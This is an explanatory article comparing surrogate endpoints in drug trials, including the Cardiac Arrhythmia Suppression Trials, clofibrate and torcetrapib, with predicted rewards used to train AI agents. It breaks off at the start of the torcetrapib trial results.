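# Surrogate endpoint failures in drug approval and what they show about predicted rewards

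## What is a surrogate endpoint, and what is a predicted reward?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that patients care about. To test a blood-pressure drug, researchers could follow thousands of people for years and count the strokes. Regulators also accept a faster method for these drugs, in which researchers measure blood pressure after a few weeks and treat a drop as a sign that fewer strokes will follow. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar delay when they want to train a system towards a result that takes months to arrive. They can instead train it on a forecast of the result. A training score computed from such a forecast is called a predicted reward.

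Medicine has relied on surrogate endpoints for decades, and a few of them misled doctors so badly that patients died. How much of this applies to AI depends on how closely predicted rewards resemble surrogate endpoints, which is hard to judge without exact definitions.

### Outcomes, biomarkers and surrogates

Most of the medical vocabulary comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a clinical outcome as one that describes or reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". Death, heart attacks, pain and the ability to climb stairs are all clinical outcomes. A biomarker is a characteristic measured as an indicator of a biological process or of the body's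 response to a treatment, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour on a scan. Cholesterol level is also a biomarker. Patients cannot feel it, and lowering it does not in itself benefit them.

An endpoint is the variable that a trial's statisticians analyse, and its definition specifies exactly what to measure and when. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that investigators use as an endpoint because they expect it to predict a clinical outcome.

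T denotes the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the clinical outcome. In the blood-pressure trial, T is the drug, S is the pressure reading and Y is whether the patient has a stroke. S predicts Y if knowing S improves a guess about Y, meaning that E[Y | S = s], the average outcome among people whose surrogate value is s, changes as s changes.

### Why trials use surrogates

Clinical outcomes tend to come late and to affect few of the people in a trial, so trials that measure them often have to be long and large. Suppose that 2% of untreated patients have a stroke in a given year and that a new drug prevents a quarter of those strokes. A one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have, on average, 20 strokes without the drug and 15 with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the trial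 would need about 11,000 patients in each group. Suppose the drug also lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average, and that patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15 points. A trial that measures only blood pressure would have the same chance of detecting that effect with about 140 patients in each group, and it could finish in weeks.

Cancer trials involve the same trade-off. According to FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), investigators can see a drug's effect on tumour growth quickly, but measuring its effect on survival takes longer and sometimes requires larger trials. Testing the outcome directly can also be unethical. For example, once doctors have effective drugs for high blood pressure, they cannot ethically give half the patients in a long trial a placebo (a dummy pill) to see how many have strokes.

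Approving drugs on surrogate endpoints is ordinary practice. According to FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45% of new drugs on a surrogate between 2010 and 2012. *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* (McIntyre, 2024) cites a review that found 48% for 1995–1997 and 60% for 2015–2017. These figures don't follow a steady trend, but all are roughly half. The share is higher in cancer, at 71% of approvals between 2006 and 2017 in another review that McIntyre cites.

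### Validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates

Regulators grade surrogates by the evidence that S predicts Y when a treatment changes S. A validated surrogate has a clear biological mechanism behind it and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists blood pressure for stroke and heart attack, and the amount of HIV in the blood for control of the disease. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has strong biological or epidemiological support but too few clinical data to show that it predicts the outcome. FDA has put the disappearance of bacteria from the sputum of tuberculosis patients in this class. Many biomarkers are in neither class. For example, a fever-reducing drug lowers the temperature of a patient with an infection, but the drop doesn't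 show whether the drug affects the infection.

A company whose drug improves a validated surrogate can win ordinary ("traditional") approval without running a trial that measures the clinical outcome. A reasonably likely surrogate can support only accelerated approval, which the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* limits to the illnesses in its title. FDA lets the drug on the market, generally requires a confirmatory trial to show whether the predicted benefit is real, and may withdraw the approval if that trial fails. These trials often do not settle the question. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that 43% of 46 cancer uses approved this way had demonstrated a clinical benefit after at least five years.

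Both grades are less certain than their names suggest. In a 2024 draft, FDA describes "reasonably likely" as a matter of judgment based on biological plausibility and whatever data exist. The draft was still not final in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026). *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites reviews in which many "validated" surrogates lacked sufficient evidence of a link to any clinical outcome. In a newer draft on evidence of effectiveness, from June 2026, FDA still prefers a clinical endpoint "when feasible" and treats a surrogate as an alternative that needs scientific justification, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

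### How to read a trial result

On September 4, 2026, FDA granted accelerated approval to camizestrant, a pill for advanced breast cancer, for patients whose blood test shows a mutation that makes standard hormone treatment less effective. The decision was based on SERENA-6, a trial of 315 patients funded by the drug's maker, AstraZeneca. Its endpoint was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Half the patients on camizestrant reached that point within 16.0 months, compared with 9.2 months for those who stayed on their existing hormone drug, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Camizestrant Approved on ESR1 Blood Test* (2026). The hazard ratio was 0.44.

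Four terms recur in results like this one.

- Randomization means that chance decides who gets the drug, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck.
- The relative risk is the share of treated patients who suffer an event divided by the share of comparison patients who do, so that 6 in 100 against 4 in 100 gives 1.5.
- The hazard ratio compares the rates at which events happen, from moment to moment, among patients who have not yet had one; the 0.44 in SERENA-6 means that patients on camizestrant progressed or died at a little under half the rate of the others.
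- A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 trials.

For both ratios, 1 means no difference. When the event is death, a ratio above 1 means the drug group fared worse. A confidence interval that runs from below 1 to above 1 is compatible with either benefit or harm.

In SERENA-6, the surrogate S is progression-free survival, and the outcome Y that matters most is how long and how well the patients live. FDA's advisory committee voted 6 to 3 in April that the balance of benefit and risk was unfavourable. The agency's reviewers objected that the trial did not test whether switching drugs when the mutation appears is better than waiting until a scan shows growth. FDA has since required confirmatory studies.

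### Reinforcement learning and the predicted reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring what it did and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, and the rule the program uses to choose an action in each situation is called its policy.

A subscription company might use an AI agent to answer customers' messages. The situation is the conversation so far and the customer's account record. An action is the next reply, a refund, or a transfer to a human colleague. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and those probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers in the model, usually written θ.

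*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training agents of this kind, describes the process formally. At each step the agent observes the situation x, draws an action a from its policy π_θ(a | x), and moves to a new situation. Training adjusts θ to maximize the expected total reward. In that paper's setting the reward comes only at the end of an episode, which for the customer-service agent is the end of the conversation.

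A single score at the end of a conversation does not show which of twenty replies earned it. *RELACE* (2026), another paper on language agents, describes how sparse or delayed rewards destabilize training for this reason. The subscription company has a harder version of the problem, because it wants customers who are still subscribed in a year. Let Y be 1 if the customer is still subscribed then and 0 if not. If a conversation ends today, the company won't know Y for a year, and by then it may well have replaced the model that wrote the replies.

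However, the company knows which customers stayed after its old conversations. It can use those conversations to fit an outcome predictor, a model f that takes a finished conversation and estimates the probability that Y = 1. The predictor might learn that customers whose complaint ended in a solution tended to stay, and that customers who had to explain themselves three times tended to leave. The company then no longer has to wait to see whether a customer stays. When the agent finishes a conversation, the company uses the predictor's estimate, say 0.82, as the reward.

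In one training step, the agent might try four ways of handling the same complaint, which the predictor scores 0.71, 0.82, 0.64 and 0.79, for an average of 0.74. The training algorithm then adjusts θ to make the two attempts above the average more likely and the two below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. It may repeat this for many thousands of complaints. After the company has fitted the predictor, the calculation never uses a customer's actual decision to stay or leave.

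An agent can sometimes be trained on a late outcome itself instead of a forecast of it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained agents to run simulated businesses, where a bad decision about stock can drive customers away days later. The researchers restored a saved simulation to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the agent continue from it four times, up to day 89. Each valid continuation received a reward of 1 if it earned more profit than an earlier reference run from the same morning. The reward is therefore based on the late outcome, at least inside the simulation. This method needs a simulator whose later days can stand for real ones. A company is unlikely to have one for a real customer's mood over the next twelve months, so it may be tempted to use a forecast instead.

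### How the drug and the agent correspond

The two cases line up piece by piece.

| | Drug trial | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment (T) | The drug | A change of policy |
| Surrogate (S) | A quick measurement, such as blood pressure | The forecast that the customer will still subscribe in a year |
| Outcome (Y) | Survival | Whether the customer does still subscribe in a year |
| Patients or customers without the treatment | The placebo group | The past conversations on which the company fitted the forecast |

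The last row is the loosest match. Placebo patients and past customers both show how S and Y are related when nobody has applied T. But a placebo group is followed over the same months as the treated group, and randomization makes the two comparable, so investigators who wait long enough can measure the drug's effect on Y. Old conversations don't allow this comparison because they come from other customers in another year, under whatever policy (or human staff) the company had then, and they contain no outcomes for the new policy.

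T differs too. A drug is one fixed molecule, and a trial tests it once on the surrogate. Training produces a long series of policies, each a small change from the last and chosen because it raises S.

The company still reasons as the drug developer does. S has been associated with Y in the past and is quick to observe, so the company chooses the treatment that does best on S. Even if the first two claims are true and carefully checked, choosing a treatment to maximize S can kill patients. After a heart attack, frequent extra heartbeats strongly predict sudden death. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, three drugs that substantially reduced those beats markedly increased mortality, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group.

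## What happened when drugs that suppressed arrhythmias were tested against death?

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle. In the months afterwards, the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, often contract early, and many patients never notice. These extra beats are one kind of arrhythmia, or disturbed heart rhythm. In the 1970s and 1980s cardiologists treated them, with good evidence, as a warning of sudden death.

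### The case for suppressing extra beats

About 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* (1999), a registry entry by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Half of those deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that a fatal arrhythmia had caused them. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that patients with more frequent extra beats had fourfold higher mortality.

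By 1982, epidemiological studies indicated that complex extra beats contributed to the risk of sudden death independently of how much heart muscle the patient had lost, according to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*. This was evidence against the possibility that a badly damaged heart caused both the extra beats and early death, and that the beats themselves did no harm.

In the 1970s doctors found that lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, suppressed arrhythmias. It seemed obvious that such drugs would prevent early deaths after a heart attack, the cardiologist John Hampton recalls in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015). By about 1980, he writes, cardiologists assumed that a drug could reduce deaths only if it first suppressed the "warning" arrhythmias. His group therefore planned to study a new drug's effect on arrhythmias before anyone studied its effect on survival.

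Several long-term trials of antiarrhythmic drugs, with at least 100 patients each, had compared death rates, and none had found a statistically significant effect. NHLBI listed four possible reasons: the investigators had chosen the wrong drugs, enrolled too few patients, enrolled the wrong patients, or treated something that did not affect mortality. The first three were reasons to run a better trial with better drugs.

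### Flecainide and encainide reach the market

Two such drugs came to market in the United States, flecainide in 1986 and encainide in 1987. Both suppressed extra beats more effectively than the older drugs, and patients tolerated them better.

FDA had approved the drugs for two uses, not for everyone with extra beats, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial by a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist. The first was immediately life-threatening arrhythmia, such as sustained ventricular tachycardia, in which the ventricles race without pause. The second was less severe arrhythmia that caused symptoms, if the doctor judged that the benefit outweighed the drug's known risk of making some patients' rhythm worse.

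According to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, clinical trials of antiarrhythmic drugs had tested only whether they reduced rhythm abnormalities. The manufacturers did have safety records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, but Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that these showed no sign of the danger that emerged later. Such records can easily miss a rise in deaths, because some people with heart disease die during any study, and without a comparable group not taking the drug, nobody can tell how many would have died anyway.

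Many doctors prescribed the drugs outside their approved uses, to suppress benign extra beats in people who felt well. Manufacturers marketed the drugs vigorously, and Maloney says their journal advertisements played down the risk of drug-induced arrhythmia. A survey taken before the trial results came out got replies from 252 US cardiologists, only a quarter of those approached. About half of those who replied said they gave antiarrhythmic drugs to patients like those the trial would enrol, although a beta-blocker (a class of heart drug discussed below) was the most common first choice. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, according to the manufacturers' estimate.

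### The pilot study

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, began planning a proper test in 1982. Its pilot study enrolled 502 patients who had recently had a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. Investigators randomly assigned them to a year of encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or placebo. The investigators counted a treatment as effective if it cut extra beats by more than 70% and nearly eliminated runs of consecutive extra beats.

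Flecainide met this standard in 83% of patients, encainide in 70%, moricizine in 66%, imipramine in 52% and placebo in 37%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010). In the placebo group, extra beats became significantly less frequent in the first few weeks, and less frequent again between the third and twelfth months. The study had enrolled people when their counts were high, and a count that varies from day to day will tend to be lower at the reading after a high one. A doctor who prescribed one of these drugs and then saw fewer extra beats would have credited the drug with some of this natural decline.

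Judging a drug's safety without a comparison group can also be misleading. Within a year, 19% of patients in the placebo group had a serious event, such as death, heart failure or a worse arrhythmia, that doctors could have blamed on an antiarrhythmic drug if the patients had been taking one.

NHLBI did not intend the pilot to measure an effect on deaths, and it was too small to do so. The pilot showed that investigators could recruit such patients and that three of the drugs suppressed arrhythmias without obvious toxicity. NHLBI dropped imipramine and tested the other three in a full trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

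### How CAST worked

Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, with a target of 4,400 patients. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. The primary outcome was death from arrhythmia, and death from any cause was a secondary outcome.

Each patient went through a titration phase, in which doctors tried the drugs one after another, at more than one dose, until they found one that removed at least 80% of the extra beats. Everyone knew what the patient was taking. Patients whose arrhythmia got worse, or who could not tolerate the drugs, left at this point. By March 30, 1989, 2,309 patients had entered titration and 1,727 (75%) had responded. The investigators then randomly assigned each responder to either the drug that had worked for that patient or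 a matching placebo.

Before the comparison started, investigators had confirmed that drug treatment suppressed each patient's arrhythmia, so a failure to save lives could not be blamed on patients who had not responded.

The designers were confident enough to plan a one-tailed test, which looks only for evidence of benefit. In March 1987 the trial's safety board, independent experts who review the results while a trial is running, met and asked for two changes. It cut the permitted chance of a false claim of benefit from 5% to 2.5% and added a boundary for harm. Repeated checks of accumulating data will eventually show a large difference by chance, so the boundary sets how extreme the excess of deaths must be at each check before the board treats it as a real effect. The board called the boundary advisory and, DeMets and Friedman write, did not expect to need it.

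### The early stop

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, for 1,147 patients in two groups labelled X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in group X and 19 among 571 in group Y. Board members did not know which group was taking the placebo and chose not to find out, because the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected by the end and the trial was meant to test long-term use.

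The gap widened over the winter. The board learned which group was which in a conference call on March 2, 1989, and asked the clinics to search for deaths they had not yet reported. It met in mid-April, found that the results had crossed the boundary for harm, and recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. By then, the trial had recorded about 15% of the planned number of events.

The search for unreported deaths also changed the count for the previous September from 3 against 19 to 10 against 22. DeMets and Friedman point out that only the first count would have crossed the boundary for harm. If the board had acted in September, it would have stopped a major trial on evidence that weakened as late reports arrived, and doctors who believed in suppression would have had a reason to dismiss the result. But some patients on the drugs died because the board waited.

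The trial's *Preliminary report* (August 1989) reported that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). This was one additional death for about every 22 patients who took the drugs. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5).

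In 1991 the investigators published a fuller count, after the last reports had come in. DeMets and Friedman reproduce it by cause.

| Death or cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Due to arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac cause | 17 | 5 |
| Not cardiac | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Eight of these 89 events were cardiac arrests from which doctors revived the patient, and seven of the eight patients were on the drugs. Nearly all the excess events in the drug group had cardiac causes, and the largest part were deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

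After CAST stopped testing the two drugs, the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to reserve them for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias. CAST had not tested them in patients with those arrhythmias, and the investigators wrote that they did not know whether the result applied to patients unlike those they had enrolled.

### Why the drugs killed

Doctors already knew that antiarrhythmic drugs can cause arrhythmias. They thought this risk could be recognized and managed, especially in patients as mildly affected as these. But Pratt and Moye note that the excess of arrhythmic deaths in CAST continued throughout the trial, and they suggest that the mechanism might be peculiar to patients of this kind.

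The 1991 analysis found no difference between the drug and placebo groups in fainting, heart failure, chest pain, new heart attacks or non-fatal episodes of ventricular tachycardia, so doctors could not have detected the danger by watching for these milder events. The investigators concluded that the mechanism behind the excess deaths remained unknown.

Cardiologists have since favoured an explanation involving blood supply. Both drugs block sodium channels in heart muscle cells, which slows the electrical signal that makes the muscle contract. Where the muscle is scarred or short of blood, a slowed signal can loop back and re-excite tissue it has already passed, and the ventricles then quiver without pumping, which is called ventricular fibrillation. On this account, a patient could take the drug safely for months, with very few extra beats, and die when an artery narrowed again. Maloney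 had suggested in 1989 that drug-induced arrhythmia might make ventricular fibrillation easier to trigger while the heart is short of blood.

Some of the trial data fit this explanation. The deaths were spread over the whole follow-up, as expected if they were linked to shortages of blood, which occur at unpredictable times. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with three on placebo, although new heart attacks were equally common in both groups. A 1991 analysis by Akiyama and colleagues, listed by NHLBI, also reported an increased risk after the type of heart attack that tends to leave living muscle poorly supplied with blood. However, the drugs also weaken the heart's contraction, which could account for some of the deaths from shock without any arrhythmia. CAST's death counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but both involve an effect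 on the heart that counting extra beats doesn't measure.

### Moricizine and the first fourteen days

The safety board let the third drug, moricizine, continue. It differs pharmacologically from the other two. Only 272 patients had been assigned to it or its placebo, and few of them had died, with a slightly lower death rate on the drug.

The investigators redesigned the study, now called CAST-II, to enrol patients at higher risk. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they accepted only people within 4 to 90 days of a heart attack whose left ventricle pumped out 40% or less of its blood at each beat, and they allowed a higher dose. In the first trial, deaths during the titration phase had seemed more frequent than expected, but every patient in that phase had taken an active drug, so the investigators could not tell whether the drugs were responsible. In CAST-II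 they randomized patients from the first day and ran titration as a separate 14-day comparison with placebo.

In those 14 days, 17 of the 665 patients on moricizine (2.6%) died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not receive it (0.5%). The board had seen the gap grow from 12 events against 3 in April 1991 to 15 against 3 in July, when it recommended stopping.

An earlier study, *Prevalence and characteristics of proarrhythmia from moricizine*, had rated the drug's risk as low and suggested that it might offer the best balance of risk and benefit among first-choice drugs. All 29 drug-induced arrhythmias in that study occurred within ten days of the first dose.

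Moricizine made little difference for patients who got through the first two weeks. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on the drug and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of arrhythmia, a gap that could easily be due to chance. By the summer of 1991, the investigators estimated a less than 8% chance that the completed trial would show a survival benefit.

CAST-II also changes how the first trial's figures should be read. The relative risk of 2.5 for encainide and flecainide covers only patients who had survived titration, so it leaves out any deaths the drugs caused in the first days of treatment.

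### Patients who responded did better, and the drugs still killed

The successes that cardiologists saw with these drugs before 1989 were real. In 1995 researchers compared 1,778 patients from the two trials whose extra beats had been easy to suppress during titration with 1,173 whose beats had been hard to suppress. The easy group had fewer arrhythmic deaths, with a relative risk of 0.59. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, the relative risk was 0.66, still a third lower and unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.013).

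So patients whose abnormal beats were easily suppressed did survive more often, but they also had healthier hearts. They were less likely to have had heart failure or an earlier heart attack, and their hearts pumped more strongly. The researchers adjusted for these and other differences, and the remaining association probably reflects damage that their measurements did not capture. If so, a patient's response to the drug indicates the condition of the heart, as an exercise test does, whether or not the patient goes on taking the drug.

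An invented example shows how this could mislead a careful doctor. Suppose that without treatment 3% of responders and 9% of non-responders would die within a year, and that the drug doubles the risk for anyone who keeps taking it. The doctor tries the drug on everybody, then continues it only in those who respond. By the end of the year, 6% of the responders and 9% of the non-responders have died. The drug has doubled the responders' death rate, but because they still died less often than the non-responders, successful treatment appears to have cut mortality by a third.

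CAST avoided this trap by randomizing only responders, the patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the remaining difference between its groups was the drug. The low death rate on placebo supports the same explanation. Pratt and Moye found that the placebo patients, all of whom had frequent extra beats at enrolment, died of arrhythmia about as rarely as heart attack patients with no arrhythmia had in earlier trials. Titration had picked out a group with unusually good prospects, and the drugs then worsened those prospects.

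### Warnings before 1989

Around 1980, nine years before CAST stopped, Hampton's group in Nottingham tested lorcainide, a drug in the same subclass as flecainide and encainide. They randomized about 100 patients, within an hour of their admission for a heart attack, to lorcainide or placebo for six weeks. The trial was designed to detect a 25% reduction in serious arrhythmias, and it found a significant reduction. As in CAST, however, more patients died on the drug than on placebo (9 of 48 compared with 1 of 47).

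The difference didn't particularly worry the researchers. The overall death rate, about 10%, was what they had expected, they saw no pattern in the causes, and small trials often produced odd results. They had not specified death as an outcome in advance, so under the rules of trial conduct they were supposed to treat the difference as a hypothesis for someone else to test. Their caution was partly reasonable. If lorcainide had no effect on survival, a split at least that uneven would occur in roughly 1.5% of trials of this size, so with many small trials under way, chance could plausibly produce one. But the result still called for a follow-up, and nobody did one.

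The Lancet rejected the paper at once, as did two or three cardiology journals. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide, and the researchers moved on to clot-dissolving drugs. The results came out in 1993, after the researchers had added "publication bias" to the title. Accounts differ on why publication took so long. *Testing Treatments* says that trials suggesting the drugs were lethal went unreported for commercial reasons, and cites the lorcainide paper among others. Hampton says that commercial considerations ended the drug's development but had nothing to do with his trial, which went unpublished because journals did not want it and the researchers lost interest. Chalmers (2015), in *The true lorcainide story*, commends them for eventually publishing it.

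The lorcainide trial alone might not have changed practice, but other evidence had been published. A 1983 review of the accumulated trials found no sign that antiarrhythmic drugs reduced deaths. In 1988 MacMahon and colleagues pooled 14 trials of lidocaine given around the time of a heart attack and estimated that the odds of early death were about a third higher on the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 95% higher. The next year, a pooled analysis of eight hospital trials of the same treatment found a statistically significant increase in mortality. These two analyses were therefore only indirect evidence about long-term treatment with flecainide. Hampton thinks adding his trial would have strengthened their conclusions.

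### Beta-blockers, which failed the surrogate and saved lives

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its workload by blocking the effects of adrenaline. In the late 1970s Hampton's group tested them after heart attacks, found little or no effect on arrhythmias, lost interest, and turned to lorcainide.

Larger trials then measured deaths. In one, published in 1981, 40 of 698 patients on metoprolol died within 90 days, compared with 62 of 697 on placebo, a reduction of 36%. The same year, a Norwegian trial found that timolol reduced both deaths and repeat heart attacks. NHLBI's own trial tested propranolol's effect on deaths from any cause. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* reports that its statisticians planned a two-tailed test. The trial stopped nine months early because the benefit was clear.

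By the time NHLBI planned CAST, beta-blockers were the only antiarrhythmic drugs that had reduced mortality after a heart attack. NHLBI noted that their many other actions might account for the benefit, and Maloney thought the benefit was apparently unrelated to the suppression of extra beats. Flecainide would have ranked near the top of the available drugs for suppressing extra beats and beta-blockers near the bottom, but the order reverses when the drugs are ranked by their effect on deaths.

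### How many people died?

CAST measured the harm to its own patients, but the number of deaths outside the trial is much less certain. In *Deadly Medicine* (1995), the journalist Thomas Moore blamed this family of drugs for the deaths of tens of thousands of heart patients. *Testing Treatments* repeats a stronger estimate, that at the peak of their use in the late 1980s the drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States, more each year than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam war. A reference list from Cochrane (2017) traces a claim of this kind to a 2004 magazine article that cites Moore, so repeating the claim adds no independent evidence.

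Over the trial's ten months, about 4.6 more patients in every 100 died on encainide or flecainide than on placebo. If all 200,000 or so American users had run that extra risk, the drugs would have killed about 11,000 people a year. But many users were unlike the trial's patients, and some had never had a heart attack. Nobody knows how large the extra risk was for them, if there was any. A total in the tens of thousands a year would require assuming that older drugs of the same class were killing people too.

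Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for the deaths in national statistics. They fitted a straight line to the US death rate from coronary artery disease between 1982 and 1991, and checked whether the rate rose above the line when sales of the new drugs rose or dropped below it when sales fell by 75% after CAST. The death rate did neither. It was 126 per 100,000 in 1985, before flecainide, 114 and 110 in the two years of highest sales, and 103 in 1990. They concluded that their data easily excluded an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year and that they could not confirm Moore's allegations.

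A toll of this size would be hard to detect this way. Among the roughly 245 million people in the United States at the time, 10,000 deaths come to about 4 per 100,000, close to the amount the coronary death rate was falling each year anyway. The calculation assumes that the rate would otherwise have fallen in a straight line. Clot-dissolving drugs were coming into use in the same years, and if they sped up the decline, they could have masked deaths from flecainide and encainide. Still, the rates for 1987 and 1988 were slightly below a straight line drawn from 1985 to 1990, whereas a surge of deaths should have pushed them above it.

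National rates also can't reveal a harm that stays constant. Anderson and colleagues found that the new drugs did not expand the market for their class of antiarrhythmics, and that total prescriptions had been falling by 3 to 4% a year before CAST. Flecainide and encainide were largely replacing older drugs, whose effect on survival nobody had tested in a trial like CAST. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, switching patients to the new ones would not have changed the national death rate. The 1997 study is therefore good evidence against a wave of new deaths after 1986, but it doesn't show how many people this class of drugs had been killing all along.

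## Why did better cholesterol readings sometimes come with more deaths?

Cholesterol has a more mixed record as a surrogate than extra heartbeats do. Some drugs that improved cholesterol readings also prevented heart attacks and deaths, but others had no such benefit. In large trials of two drugs, clofibrate and torcetrapib, more patients died on the drug than without it.

### LDL and HDL

Cholesterol doesn't dissolve in blood, so the body moves it in particles. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry it to the tissues. Some of it lodges in artery walls and builds up into deposits, a process called atherosclerosis. If a deposit ruptures, it can cause a heart attack. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles pick up spare cholesterol and return it to the liver. A blood test measures the cholesterol in each kind of particle, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

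When researchers followed large populations, people with high LDL had more heart attacks and people with high HDL had fewer. An inherited disorder, familial hypercholesterolaemia, also supported the link between LDL and heart attacks. In people with the disorder, the liver clears too little LDL from the blood, and heart attacks often come early in life. Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein shared the 1985 Nobel Prize for working out how the liver clears LDL.

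The evidence for HDL was mostly correlational. According to NEJM Journal Watch, patients with low HDL had more coronary events even when their LDL was already low because they took statins, which make the liver produce less cholesterol. This made HDL look like a second, separate way to protect the heart. But HDL also tends to be low in people who smoke, are overweight or have diabetes, and those people have more heart attacks for other reasons.

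### Clofibrate

Clofibrate lowers fat and cholesterol in the blood. It went on sale in the United States in 1967, according to IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO trial tested whether the drug would prevent heart disease in men who had not yet developed it. Investigators in Edinburgh, Prague and Budapest recruited 15,745 men and randomly assigned the 10,627 with raised cholesterol to clofibrate or olive oil capsules. The rest, who had low cholesterol, also took olive oil and served as a second comparison group.

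Clofibrate lowered cholesterol as intended. But *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) reports 25% more deaths in the clofibrate group than among the untreated men with high cholesterol, over an average of 5.3 years in the trial and 4.3 years afterwards. Deaths were higher in the clofibrate group in all three cities, and chance would produce an overall gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

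No single disease accounted for the extra deaths. The treated men had more deaths from heart disease, stroke, cancer and other major illnesses, but most of these differences were not significant on their own. The investigators considered three explanations: slow poisoning by the drug, some harm from depleting the body's stores of cholesterol, and, as a remote possibility, chance. None fitted well. Either of the first two should have led to more deaths among men who had taken clofibrate for longer or whose cholesterol had fallen further, but the investigators found neither pattern. The timing was also hard to explain, because death rates in the two groups were equal for the first two years after the men left the trial, and then the clofibrate group's rate rose again.

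*WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1984) added four more years of follow-up and reported 877 new deaths, with 9 fewer in the clofibrate group than in the high-cholesterol comparison group. Over the whole 13 years, the clofibrate group had 70 more deaths, an excess of 11%. These figures imply an excess of about 79 deaths at the time of the earlier report, so the absolute gap had narrowed only slightly. The percentage fell mainly because men in both groups aged and died of other causes.

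One would expect this if clofibrate did harm that later wore off, or if the early gap was partly luck, because a chance gap would not be expected to keep growing. Either way, the men on clofibrate had no survival benefit after 13 years.

A second trial, the Coronary Drug Project, tested clofibrate and four other treatments that alter blood fats. It ran from 1966 to 1975 and enrolled 8,341 men who had already had a heart attack. According to *Fifteen year mortality in Coronary Drug Project patients*, the investigators found no evidence that clofibrate worked and stopped three of the other treatments early because of adverse effects (two oestrogen regimens and dextrothyroxine, a relative of thyroid hormone). Niacin modestly reduced non-fatal heart attacks but not deaths during the trial.

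Clofibrate narrowly escaped removal from the market and carried an extensive boxed warning, according to *Statins* (Junod, 2007), an article by FDA's historian.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer designed torcetrapib to raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol. It does both by blocking cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol out of HDL and into particles such as LDL.

The case for the drug rested on genetic and animal evidence as well as population data. In 1990 researchers found that people who inherit a lack of CETP have very high HDL, and coronary disease appeared to be less common where HDL was high, according to *Obicetrapib*, a review of the drug class. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, another review, describes experiments in which blocking CETP prevented atherosclerosis in rabbits.

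The main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease, other vascular disease or diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. The results below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010).

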